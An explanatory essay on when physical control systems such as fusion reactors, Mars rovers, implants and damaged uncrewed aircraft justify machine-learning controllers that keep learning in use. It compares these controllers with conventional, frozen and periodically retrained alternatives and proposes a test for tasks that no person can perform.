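# Machine learning that keeps changing in physical systems no human can operate: when to use it and what safeguards it needs

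## Physical systems whose controllers keep learning

A cyber-physical system, such as an aircraft, a power plant or an implanted device, uses computers to sense and act on physical processes. For decades engineers have run such systems on software that follows the same rules until somebody rewrites them. An evolving machine learning component, by contrast, keeps changing its behaviour after its makers put it into use. This difference matters most where the system does work that is too fast, distant, dangerous or large in scale for any person to do, because nobody can take over if the component learns the wrong thing.

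The term "cyber-physical system" is loosely defined. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies it to engineered systems that join algorithms to physical components, with surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart grid as examples. *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* (Lindhout and Reniers, 2025) reports finding no undisputed definition, and includes learning and self-adjustment in its description of a recent system. Many cyber-physical systems don't learn, however, and any decision about learning has to start with a comparison to those systems.

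### The control loop

All of these systems contain a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes how sensors measure the physical process and send the values to a controller. The controller compares them with set points, the target values for the process, and sends commands to actuators, the valves, switches and motors that act on the process. When a disturbance changes the process, the sensors detect the change and the loop repeats. It runs once a second on some satellites and a hundred times a second on some small drones.

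When a controller in a physical system makes an error, the resulting force can injure people. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send false spikes, some of them in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers normally averaged two of the three angle-of-attack readings. If one of those two strayed from the rest, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, this safeguard could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which the faulty unit sent. The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, hard enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, twelve of them seriously.

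That system used no machine learning. Its designers had reviewed, simulated and tested the algorithm without finding the gap, which appeared once in more than 28 million flight hours. A learned controller in the same control loop moves the same actuators, with people still in the cabin, and it may have to compete with conventional software whose record is that good.

### How a controller learns

A learned controller stores what it has learned in parameters, numbers that determine how its inputs turn into outputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee in the United States, describes training as the adjustment of these numbers, of which a large network has millions or billions, to make a loss function small. The loss function measures the model's errors on its training data. The simplest rule for the adjustment is:

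new parameters = old parameters − step size × error gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the error rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting a fraction of the gradient from the parameters moves each one in the direction that lowers the error. In reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, the usual aim is to raise a reward, so the update adds a fraction of the reward's gradient instead.

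Suppose a simple model with one parameter, *w*, predicts that a vehicle's turning acceleration equals *w* times the deflection of a control surface, and *w* is 2.0. Part of the surface breaks off and the true value drops to 1.2. At a deflection of 1, the prediction is now 0.8 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is also 0.8, and with a step size of 0.5 the first three updates bring *w* to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. With a step size of 2.5, they send *w* to 0, 3.0 and −1.5, further from 1.2 each time. If the surface does not move, the gradient is zero, so *w* does not change even if it is wrong.

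The learning rule is the same in a laboratory and in flight, but systems differ in when they run it and whether anyone checks the updated controller before it takes control.

### Four cases, from fixed software to online learning

**Fixed software** has no learned parameters. People write the control law and choose its numbers. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German university satellite launched in January 2025, points itself with such a law. The law sets the turning force based on how far the satellite points away from its target and how fast it is rotating. Engineers worked out and tuned the settings by hand (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*).

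Software that does not learn still changes when its makers issue a new version, and a new version can introduce a fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. The case record at NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of US investigations, lists 22 minor injuries. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, attributes the underlying susceptibility to a software update in an onboard computer. The US record lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as open.

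A **frozen model** is a learned component that no longer changes once somebody has approved it. InnoCube also provides an example. Djebko and colleagues trained a neural network entirely in simulation to point the satellite, then uploaded it and kept its parameters fixed in orbit. During training, they varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by up to 15% per axis, so the network learned from many slightly different satellites. Its inputs also included two successive states of the satellite and the last command, which together indicated how the craft was responding. A frozen model can therefore cope with a good deal of variation and adapt its commands without changing its parameters.

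In the third case, a **model retrained and replaced at intervals**, engineers train a new version away from the running system and then swap it in. InnoCube did this once. Early tests in orbit showed that the part of the network driving the reaction wheels (spinning masses that turn the satellite) did well enough without the part driving the magnetic coils. Operational and safety requirements had also changed. The team took the wheel part, trained it further on the ground and flew the result. The National Academies consider it necessary to detect novel conditions, collect data on them and retrain for any learned system that will meet things its designers did not foresee. People can test each new version before it goes into use, but the old version stays in control until then, so this method can't respond to a change within seconds.

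**Online learning** updates a model from new data while the system is operating. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a trial on a four-rotor drone carrying an extra load that raised its mass by 35%. A network trained in simulation predicted how the drone would move, and a separate controller used those predictions to plan. Only 100 numbers could change in flight, equal to about 1% of the network's weights. Updating them cut the position error by 21% on a figure-of-eight course and by 26% on a circle. A conventional control method also ran underneath the learned part for robustness.

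Damage is a harder test than extra weight. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) tested a quadrotor with clipped propeller tips, with a 60-gram load, and with both. The tracking error fell sharply after a single update. But the learning ran on a separate workstation that sent the drone commands 50 times a second, and an aircraft out of contact could not rely on that setup.

A controller that learns online can update its model only when the model's predictions are poor. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes an aircraft model that compares predicted with measured angular accelerations over a sliding window of recent data. Its coefficients change only when the mismatch exceeds a threshold, and below that threshold the controller behaves like a frozen one. This is meant to stop the coefficients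 from drifting in normal flight, when the original model is accurate enough.

Between 2006 and 2008, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a crewed aircraft with a neural network that learned in flight, and compared the aircraft's handling with and without the network under simulated faults. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), engineers had to alter the network's inputs, add a factor that shrinks its weights to prevent overfitting, and insert dead zones into the adaptation rules. The project also revealed the problem of unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. This matters because unexpected faults are the main reason to want a controller that learns.

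Periodic retraining and online learning are both forms of evolving machine learning, but periodic retraining produces a finished version that a reviewer can test, while online learning may put a version in control that has never existed before. A false sensor reading can also affect an online learner for longer. It can make a frozen controller issue a bad command without changing its parameters, but an online learner may update its parameters using the reading and keep acting on it after the sensor has recovered.

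### Harm, risk, safety and security

Engineers use the words harm, risk and safe more narrowly than most people do. The National Academies adapt their definitions from an international guide for writers of standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Safety risk depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so the term covers a rare reactor meltdown as well as a common car crash. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level.

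Safety in this sense is always judged against a tolerable level of risk, which can change. The committee points out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline passenger would today. Engineers cannot set the level alone, since companies, regulators and the public all have a stake in it, and quantifying it is a separate task.

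Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety slightly differently, as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove. They treat risk as an expected cost, which can be calculated only if the probabilities are known. Online learning makes those probabilities harder to know, because the controller in use is slightly different from the one whose failures were counted last month. The National Academies' threshold is easier to base a decision on, but a risk figure below it is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking that its underlying probabilities still hold.

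Safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm, whatever its cause, and security is protection against deliberate interference. Lindhout and Reniers report that managing safety has become entangled with managing security as plants and hospitals connect their machines to outside networks and services. An intruder with access to a control loop can cause the same physical damage as a design error.

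### The operating domain and distribution shift

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system is allowed to work. For an automated car, it might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the system detects when it has left the domain and stops operating, but the National Academies warn that a detector that relies on machine learning will also make mistakes.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The committee identifies three causes: the training data may cover parts of the operating domain thinly, they may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or situations that were rare in training may become common. The third can happen when a hospital adopts an imaging model built on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients. Distribution shift can have serious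 consequences because, in the committee's view, a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and current methods have difficulty recognising such inputs.

The committee uses the term "operating domain" inconsistently. Its chapter on engineering treats gaps between the training data and the operating domain as a danger, while its summary describes the domain as whatever the training data cover. The second definition does little harm for a frozen model, but an online learner gathers data as it operates, so each flight would widen the domain in which it is permitted to operate. People have to state and approve the domain, and new data alone should not extend it.

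The National Academies caution that a single model robust enough to handle distribution shift in every condition may be extremely conservative and so perform poorly. They call for methods that combine robustness with real-time adaptation. This is the best general argument for letting a controller learn in use, but it comes from a research agenda reflecting knowledge at the end of 2024. It identifies a promising direction and does not show that any particular system is safe enough.

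### An example aircraft

In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft has a controller that relearns how the aircraft responds after damage in flight. While the aircraft is intact, the controller uses a model that its makers trained and tested before delivery. When part of a control surface tears away, the same command produces a different motion, and the model's predictions stop matching the sensor readings. No pilot is aboard to compensate, so the controller updates its model from the few seconds of flight since the damage and uses it to keep the aircraft in the air. The aircraft may reach a runway if the controller learns well, but a controller that learns badly may lose an aircraft that a simpler one could have brought down in an empty field. People on the ground would be most at risk.

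The lack of a pilot seems to be a reason to use a controller that learns, since nothing else on board can adapt to the damage. But it also means no one is there to notice if the learning goes wrong and switch it off. If no person can do the task, does that justify using a controller that keeps changing, and under what conditions?

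## Which tasks people cannot perform

A task should count as one people cannot perform only if no trained person, with the best tools and a remote link, could do it as quickly and precisely as it requires.

The test includes a remote link because people can often work through a machine in a place that would kill them. The best tools include displays, alarms, planning software and robotic arms. They do not include a device that senses, decides and acts without waiting for its user, since that device would be doing the task itself. As for time, a person can do the task only if:

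signal delay in both directions + time to notice and decide + time for the machine to respond < time until the error is beyond correction

A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and several seconds or more to make sense of an unfamiliar fault. Even when people are quick enough, a task may require more precision than they have or more decisions than any team could handle.

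A task does not meet the test if people can do it, even if they do it less well than a machine, at greater cost or unwillingly. Automating it may still be a good idea, but the case for doing so depends on comparing the machine with the people who do the work now, who can stay on as a backup. When a task does meet the test, there is no human record to compare the machine with, and the alternatives are to use a simpler machine or leave the task undone.

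### Reaction time: fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for nuclear fusion. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat, but it also makes the plasma unstable. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, explain that without feedback any vertical displacement grows exponentially:

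displacement after time *t* = starting displacement × e^(growth rate × *t*)

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) reports how fast a displacement of the plasma grows in TCV, a Swiss tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The growth rate was 150 per second at an elongation (the ratio of the plasma's height to its width) of 1.44, and more than 1,400 per second at 1.9. With exponential growth, a displacement of one millimetre would reach ten centimetres in about 31 milliseconds at the lower rate and about three milliseconds at the higher one, so the plasma would hit the wall long before an operator could press a button.

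Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator, then fixed its weights and let it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. At the higher growth rate, the network could issue only about seven commands in the time a displacement takes to grow by a factor of e, or 2.7. It still held the plasma's shape with an average error of 1.6 centimetres. In another experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the whole control period of 200 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to react.

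The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego has similar time limits. Its standard system adjusts 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, and a separate loop corrects the vertical position 20,000 times a second. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced the shaping loop with a learned controller that issued a command every 250 microseconds. In one discharge the team switched off the fast vertical loop after three seconds, and control did not get worse. Conventional software takes one to two milliseconds to work out the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, so an operator watching that boundary on a screen would see it at least four to eight commands late.

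People help keep plasmas stable by planning operating scenarios between discharges. Xing and colleagues cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better scenarios cut the share of discharges ending in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, from about 15% to below 4%. Holding the plasma in place once the discharge has begun meets the test, but planning a scenario does not, because an operator has hours or months to do it.

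Machines can also do such a task badly. On EXL-50U, a tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates, 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption. Vertical displacement, which can put severe electromagnetic loads on the structure, accounted for 77% of the identified causes. Xing and colleagues let a learned controller take over in more than ten discharges, and it kept the plasma steady while it was in control. In seven representative discharges, its typical error was one to five millimetres, about the same as the conventional controller's, and it used less coil effort. Human slowness is a reason to automate this task, but it doesn't show that the controller should be a learned one, because the conventional controller is automatic too.

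The tearing instability, a slower plasma instability, is closer to the limit of what a person could handle. In it, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, which can end the discharge. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a later analysis showing that a model could have forecast two such events on DIII-D, one 200 milliseconds ahead and the other 300. An alert operator might just manage to press a prearranged button in that time. But the task was to read profiles of density, temperature, rotation, pressure and the magnetic field, then choose a new heating power and plasma shape. The learned controller did this continuously. It was rewarded in training according to the predicted state of the plasma 25 milliseconds after each action, so it tended to act before any warning.

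One of these runs failed even though the controller reacted in time. It tried to reduce the heating power, but the power was already at the minimum that the operators had set in advance to keep the plasma in a high-confinement state. The controller's training had not included this minimum. By setting the limit, the operators affected how the discharge ended, even though people could not have made the controller's decision while it was running.

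### Signal delay: driving and landing on Mars

Distance can rule out direct human control even of a very slow machine. Light takes up to 24 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, according to Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026), so a driver on Earth could wait up to 48 minutes between sending a command and seeing the result. People have still driven rovers on Mars for 28 years by planning the drives in advance. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), planners study images and data, mark waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan for the rover to carry out.

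The record of NASA's Perseverance rover makes it possible to compare this method with autonomous driving. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down its driving by mode up to December 2025:

| Driving mode | Total distance | Share of all driving | Longest distance in a Martian day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover follows a path from Earth | 9.9 km | 23% | 93 m | 82 m per hour |
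| Rover finds its own way round hazards | 31.9 km | 75% | 403 m | 93 m per hour |

The paper also puts the autonomous share at over 90%, apparently using a broader definition than the table's. The average rates are close, so the rover gains little speed by choosing its own path. The main advantage of autonomy is that the rover can go further before it needs new instructions. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes software that checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead and picks a clear path, while people still plan each day's activities and mark areas the rover must avoid.

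"Driving on Mars" is therefore too broad a description for the test. People can move a rover 90 metres in a day over ground they have studied, but they cannot steer it around an obstacle that first comes into view during the drive. They have not driven Perseverance 400 metres in a day over unfamiliar ground by sending it a fixed path. This limit matters only if the mission needs to cover that distance in a day.

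The rover can also stop and wait for help. In late November 2024, it crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not measure how far it had moved, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, Maimone and colleagues report, the planners turned off the standard protection against such failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's mechanical design allows it to free itself even after driving 20 metres without progress. The planners needed days to solve the problem, but the rover could safely stand still while they worked.

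On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models, which chose the waypoints using orbital images and slope data. Engineers checked more than 500,000 variables in a virtual copy of the rover before sending the commands. People normally planned the rover's routes and could have planned these. NASA JPL presents the benefits of the automation as efficiency and less work for operators, which are reasonable grounds for using it.

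People on Earth cannot control a spacecraft as it lands on Mars. NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* describes a descent that begins at nearly 20,000 kilometres per hour and ends about seven minutes later, with hundreds of events that have to happen on time. On the day of the landing in February 2021, a radio signal took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time the mission team heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, the rover was already on the ground. The descent also could not be paused until instructions arrived.

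This result depends on where the people are. Neil Armstrong could steer Apollo 11's lander past a field of boulders in 1969 because he was on board. The test applies to a system as its owners intend to use it, including their decision to send no crew. That decision is easy to defend for Mars, since nobody has yet found a way to send a person there and back.

### No link: vehicles under ice

Most radio signals fade within metres in seawater, and sound carries only small amounts of data over a few kilometres. A vehicle far beneath an ice shelf without a cable is therefore out of contact, and it cannot surface to call for help. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg's uncrewed submarine Ran spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, covering more than 1,000 kilometres and reaching 17 kilometres into the cavity under the ice. On a later expedition, in January 2024,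 it failed to return from a dive, and its operators could only guess why.

With the best tools, a person can use a cable to do some of the under-ice exploration that seems to require an autonomous vehicle. Scientists steered a slim robot called Icefin beneath Thwaites Glacier through a tether that ran down a borehole. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's Nereid Under Ice trails a hair-thin optical fibre that lets a pilot on a ship control it from ten kilometres away or more.

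But a fibre that thin can break, so a designer who can supply a link still has to plan for losing it. A disconnected vehicle has to find its way back from under the ice without human help, and that task fully meets the test. Exploring under ice meets the test only where a fibre cannot reach or would break along the way.

### Scale: avoiding collisions in orbit

A task that one person can do once may be too much for any team to do thousands of times. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. Its specialists followed the predicted approach for days, calculated the risk and sent the commands. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites made more than 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025. The satellites carry out these manoeuvres automatically, at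 a rate of about 800 a day.

The number of manoeuvres alone does not prove that people could not do the work. As a rough estimate, if each manoeuvre took an analyst one hour, 800 manoeuvres a day would require 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which would be expensive but possible.

The case that people cannot perform a task is stronger when the decisions affect each other. When a satellite moves, the forecasts for its neighbours change, so 100 analysts working separately could send two satellites into the same space. They would have to share every plan and recalculate after every change, and more analysts would mean more plans to share. At some size the coordination would take longer than the time left before the closest approach, but nobody has shown what that size is for Starlink.

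The number of manoeuvres also depends on the risk threshold the operator chooses. SpaceX moves a satellite when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds about three in ten million, whereas many operators act at one in ten thousand. The stricter threshold reduces risk but requires many more manoeuvres. Scale is the barrier most easily confused with expense, so a reviewer of such a system should ask how many decisions would remain at a more usual threshold, and how many of those depend on each other.

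### Continuous action inside the body

Some implants have to work continuously for years, including while the patient sleeps. A spinal cord stimulator relieves chronic pain by sending small electrical pulses to the nerves. When the patient coughs, bends or lies down, the distance between the electrodes and the spinal cord changes, so the same pulse becomes too strong or too weak. The Evoke stimulator, made by Saluda Medical, measures how the nerves respond to each pulse and uses the measurement to set the next one. At 50 pulses a second, it makes more than four million adjustments a day.

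No doctor or patient could make those adjustments, even with a perfect display of the nerve signals. People can do the slower work: a clinician chooses the settings at an appointment, and the patient can turn the stimulation up or down with a remote control. In the trial of Evoke, which had 134 patients, pain had fallen by at least half after a year in about 83% of those with automatic adjustment, compared with 61% of those whose stimulators did not adjust themselves.

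The trial shows why a proposal needs to separate the goal from the method. People cannot adjust every pulse, but they can relieve the pain without doing so, as more than half the patients in the comparison group got substantial relief. The case for the automatic device is therefore that it works better, and a regulator can weigh that benefit against the added risk in the usual way.

In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Medtronic system that adjusts deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in response to the patient's brain signals. Earlier versions used settings that a clinician chose and the patient could change within limits. Symptoms can vary over a day, and a clinician cannot stay with every patient to track them. A remote clinician could in principle handle some of the slower changes, but this would be far too expensive, and the patient's safety would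 depend on the connection never failing.

### Tasks that are dangerous but possible

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan contain an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and other debris. The radiation near this material is far too strong for anyone to pick it up by hand. In November 2024 the plant's operator, TEPCO, retrieved its first sample, which weighed less than a gram, with a telescopic device that workers controlled from a separate room. The operation had stopped in September when the device's cameras failed to send pictures, and it resumed in late October after workers replaced the cameras.

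This task does not meet the test. People cannot safely enter the reactor, but they can still make every decision from outside. The debris also stays where it is, so a broken camera delays the work but does not cause an accident. Removing hundreds of tonnes this way would take decades, and a more autonomous machine might be faster. The case for using one would rest on cost and delay, and would have to be weighed against the risk of the machine doing something unexpected beside damaged nuclear fuel.

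Driving and surgery fail the test more clearly, because people do both every day. A company that wants to replace drivers has to show that its system causes less harm than they do on comparable roads. A surgical robot needs a similar comparison with surgeons operating on similar patients. Distance does not necessarily make a task impossible for people. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by remote control, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds between a movement and its appearance on the screen.

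A task that people can do may include a part that they cannot. A car has to inflate its airbag within a few hundredths of a second of a collision, which is too fast for any driver to trigger it. This justifies automating the airbag but not the steering, which drivers can manage for hours. Similarly, the need to automate one very fast component of a system does not justify automating the whole system.

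### Tasks that people made too fast

People cannot intervene in some systems because designers made them too fast. Lindhout and Reniers describe automatic safety devices that respond within milliseconds, so nobody has time to stop them when they act on wrong or incomplete data. A delayed message or a faulty sensor can then cause a false alarm that sets off a harmful movement. A device that must stop a robot before it hits someone has to be fast. But if a factory sped up the robot only to increase output, slowing it down could give the worker beside it time to react.

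The same trade-off applies to lorries on a road. At 25 metres per second, a lorry 10 metres behind another is 0.4 seconds behind it. A driver usually needs longer than that to start braking, so only an automatic system can keep such a gap safely. At a gap of 50 metres, a driver has two seconds. The shorter gap saves fuel by reducing air resistance, and the task is beyond human drivers only because someone wanted that saving.

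Tokamaks fall partly into this group. Designers choose a stretched plasma because it holds heat better, but on TCV, raising the elongation from 1.44 to 1.9 made the vertical instability about nine times faster. A nearly round plasma can be vertically stable without feedback, but it holds heat less well. Operators face a similar choice over pressure. In experiments by Seo and colleagues, a conventional controller held one plasma stable at a normalised pressure of 1.7, while another plasma under conventional control at 2.3 developed a tearing instability and was lost half a second later. Fusion researchers have a strong reason to accept the faster task, because a power plant needs high pressure and good confinement.

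All of these tasks still meet the test, since no person could do them at the systems' present speed. But the designers of these systems, unlike the Mars lander's designers, could slow them down. A proposal for an automatic controller should therefore state the benefits of the higher speed and the drawbacks of a slower design. If the higher speed brings only a little more output or slightly lower fuel bills, a reviewer has good reason to prefer a design that leaves people time to act.

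### Applying the test to the example aircraft

The uncrewed cargo aircraft has lost part of a control surface and has begun to roll. In this illustration, it will become impossible to recover unless a useful correction begins within one second. The controller must therefore estimate almost immediately which commands still work, though this estimate can be rough at first and refined over the following seconds.

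Suppose a remote pilot is connected to the aircraft through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up. The signal from the aircraft takes roughly 0.24 seconds to reach the pilot, an immediate reaction takes another 0.2 seconds, and the command takes 0.24 seconds to travel back. The command therefore arrives about 0.7 seconds after the damage, and the pilot sees its effect about 0.9 seconds after the damage. That leaves time to guess at only one command, but the pilot would have to try several and compare the results to work out how the damaged aircraft responds.

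A satellite in low orbit would cut a remote pilot's signal delay to a few hundredths of a second each way, and a pilot on board would have no delay. Either pilot would still have less than a second to recognise an unfamiliar fault and work out a new way of flying, which is enough time for a simple reaction but not for this kind of reasoning. The task therefore meets the test whether or not the aircraft has a crew.

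The result covers only the first moments after the damage. People can learn to fly a damaged aircraft if it stays in the air long enough for them to experiment. In November 2003 a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft shortly after it left Baghdad. The aircraft lost all its hydraulic power, so its crew of three could no longer move the normal flight controls. They learned to steer by changing the thrust of the two engines, and they landed back at Baghdad.

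A proposal for the example aircraft should therefore divide the flight into two parts. An automatic system has to stop the roll, because no person could act in time. Once the aircraft is flying steadily, a remote pilot with a working link may be able to choose a landing place away from houses and guide the aircraft there. The owners could also give it a more stable airframe or spare control surfaces, which might extend the time to respond from one second to ten and let a pilot do more of the work.

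## Whether the task needs a controller that keeps learning

The example aircraft needs an automatic system to stop its roll after the damage, because no person could act in time. That doesn't settle what kind of automatic system it needs. The case for a controller that keeps learning has three steps:

1. People cannot do the task, so a machine has to do it.
2. Conventional automation cannot do it well enough, so the machine needs a learned model.
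3. A frozen model cannot do it well enough either, so the model has to keep learning in use.

The evidence for the first step is about people, such as their reaction time and their distance from the system, so it does not help anyone choose between controllers. The second step requires comparing conventional controllers with learned ones, and the third requires comparing frozen models with models that keep changing. A proposal that goes straight from "no pilot could do this" to "the controller must learn in flight" skips both comparisons.

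### Automation without learning

Many machines do things no person could do and contain no learned model. Examples include a car's airbag, the system that landed Perseverance on Mars, and the conventional controller on the EXL-50U tokamak.

Damage is harder for conventional control because engineers cannot write a rule for every way an aircraft might break, but they can design a controller to correct errors of unknown cause. L1 adaptive control predicts the aircraft's motion, treats any difference from the measured motion as a disturbance, and issues commands to cancel it. It needs no training data. In 2015 the Advanced Controls Research Lab at the University of Illinois tested the method on a crewed Learjet and reported four successful landings in one day, two of them with failures switched on. The lab also said the method let pilots fly "unflyable" configurations.

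*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) explains that such methods estimate a disturbance with a lag, and that shortening the lag lets in more sensor noise. A learned model of how the disturbance depends on the aircraft's motion can reduce the error from this lag. The second step can therefore be right for a particular task, but only a side-by-side test can show whether it is.

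### Learned controllers that stop learning before use

Some of the best-known learned controllers of physical systems did not learn while operating. Degrave and colleagues fixed their network's weights before it controlled any plasma, and Seo and colleagues also trained their tokamak controller in advance.

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise, sink or stay level, so its controller had to find altitudes where the wind would keep it near its target. In a 39-day test over the Pacific Ocean, a neural network did this better than the earlier hand-designed controller. The researchers had trained the network in simulation and did not update it in flight. It could still respond to changing winds because its inputs included a running estimate of the wind at different altitudes, which combined forecasts with the balloon's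 measurements.

A frozen model can also adapt to the machine it is controlling. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 networks, each to fly a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained a single network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. Its parameters don't change in flight, but it has a memory, a set of numbers that it carries from one moment to the next and updates according to how the quadrotor responds. The team could estimate a simulated quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately from these numbers alone.

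The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted to each within milliseconds. It kept one drone stable when the team replaced up to three of its propellers with a different type, although every drone in training had four identical ones. It also kept control of a simulated drone whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training, but made large errors in height. Delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds in the velocity readings made simulated drones oscillate up and down. The team did not test the loss of a propeller, which would be closer to the example aircraft's problem.

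These results make the third step harder to establish. An online learner should be shown to beat a frozen model that has a memory and has trained on a wide range of damage, not just one that treats every moment separately. Reviewers can test the frozen model with a memory before use, because the same sequence of inputs always produces the same commands.

### The alternatives, from least to most change

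| Option | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|
| Drop or redesign the task | Cases where only the original task provides the benefit |
| Conventional control | Behaviour that engineers cannot describe well enough, or changes too large for feedback to correct |
| Control designed for a range of conditions | Conditions outside the range, or tasks that need the best performance at every point within it |
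| Frozen model | Conditions too different from its training |
| Reviewed retraining | Changes that cause harm before the new version is ready |
| Online adjustment of a few bounded parameters | Changes that those parameters cannot represent or that need values outside the bounds |
| Unrestricted online learning | Situations with too little time or data to learn, or a requirement to test every version before use |

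A reviewer should start at the top and move down only when the proposer has shown that the simpler option fails. A team that has begun to design a controller can easily overlook the first option, which for the example aircraft includes fitting spare control surfaces or not flying over towns.

A controller designed for a range of conditions can fail suddenly at the edge of that range. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wing-sweep angle changed without the matching transfer of fuel. Its stability changed more than the control system could tolerate. Designers can widen the range, but Eschmann and colleagues point out that a controller without memory must then avoid any command that would endanger the weakest drone in the range, even when it is flying a much stronger one.

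Unrestricted online learning has the opposite problem. O'Connell and colleagues warn that adapting a whole neural network can produce unpredictable outputs that make the control loop unstable. In 2022 they also considered it impossible for a real robot's onboard computer to do this as fast as the control loop runs. Faster computers may solve the speed problem, but they would not make the outputs more predictable.

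### Must a system in an open environment keep adapting?

Official advice on this question seems to conflict. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance with several other US agencies and partners from five more countries. It covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical processes such as dams and water treatment. The agencies tell operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a more complex, novel one based on AI. They also advise operators to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and to ask whether their organisation can maintain an AI system.

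The National Academies, by contrast, say that many safety-critical systems work in "open worlds", where they will encounter new things even inside their operating domain. For example, a car may encounter a type of vehicle that did not exist when the car was trained. They conclude that such systems must adapt continually and require a loop of continuous improvement.

But the committee's loop uses periodic retraining rather than online learning, so it leaves time for review. The agencies also accept that a model may need attention after installation, since they list "model drift", a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, among the risks. Their advice is compatible with the committee's, and neither is an argument for letting a controller change itself during operation.

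The agencies start by asking whether to use AI at all, while the committee is mostly concerned with systems that already depend on it, especially to recognise objects. No conventional program recognises pedestrians well enough to drive a car, so a self-driving car has no established capability to fall back on, whereas a control loop governed by well-understood physics often does. For a controller, the agencies' question should therefore come first, and the committee's argument applies once the operator has a good reason to use a learned model.

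### How quickly the safety margin runs out

The speed of the change determines whether reviewed retraining is enough. A system needs online learning only if:

time until the safety margin runs out < time to make, review and install an update

The safety margin is how much more change the present controller can tolerate before harm becomes possible. If conditions change at a steady rate, the time available is the margin divided by that rate. This calculation also assumes that the system has no safe state in which to wait. The Perseverance rover could stand still while people on Earth solved a problem, so it did not need to learn during a drive.

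For the example aircraft, the margin runs out within one second of the damage, while making and reviewing an update would take weeks. The aircraft clearly passes this test, but it may still not need online learning. Before delivery, its makers could prepare and review models for different kinds of damage, and the aircraft could select the one that best matches its motion. Conventional adaptive control or a frozen model with memory might also respond in time. Online learning is necessary only for damage that these alternatives cannot handle.

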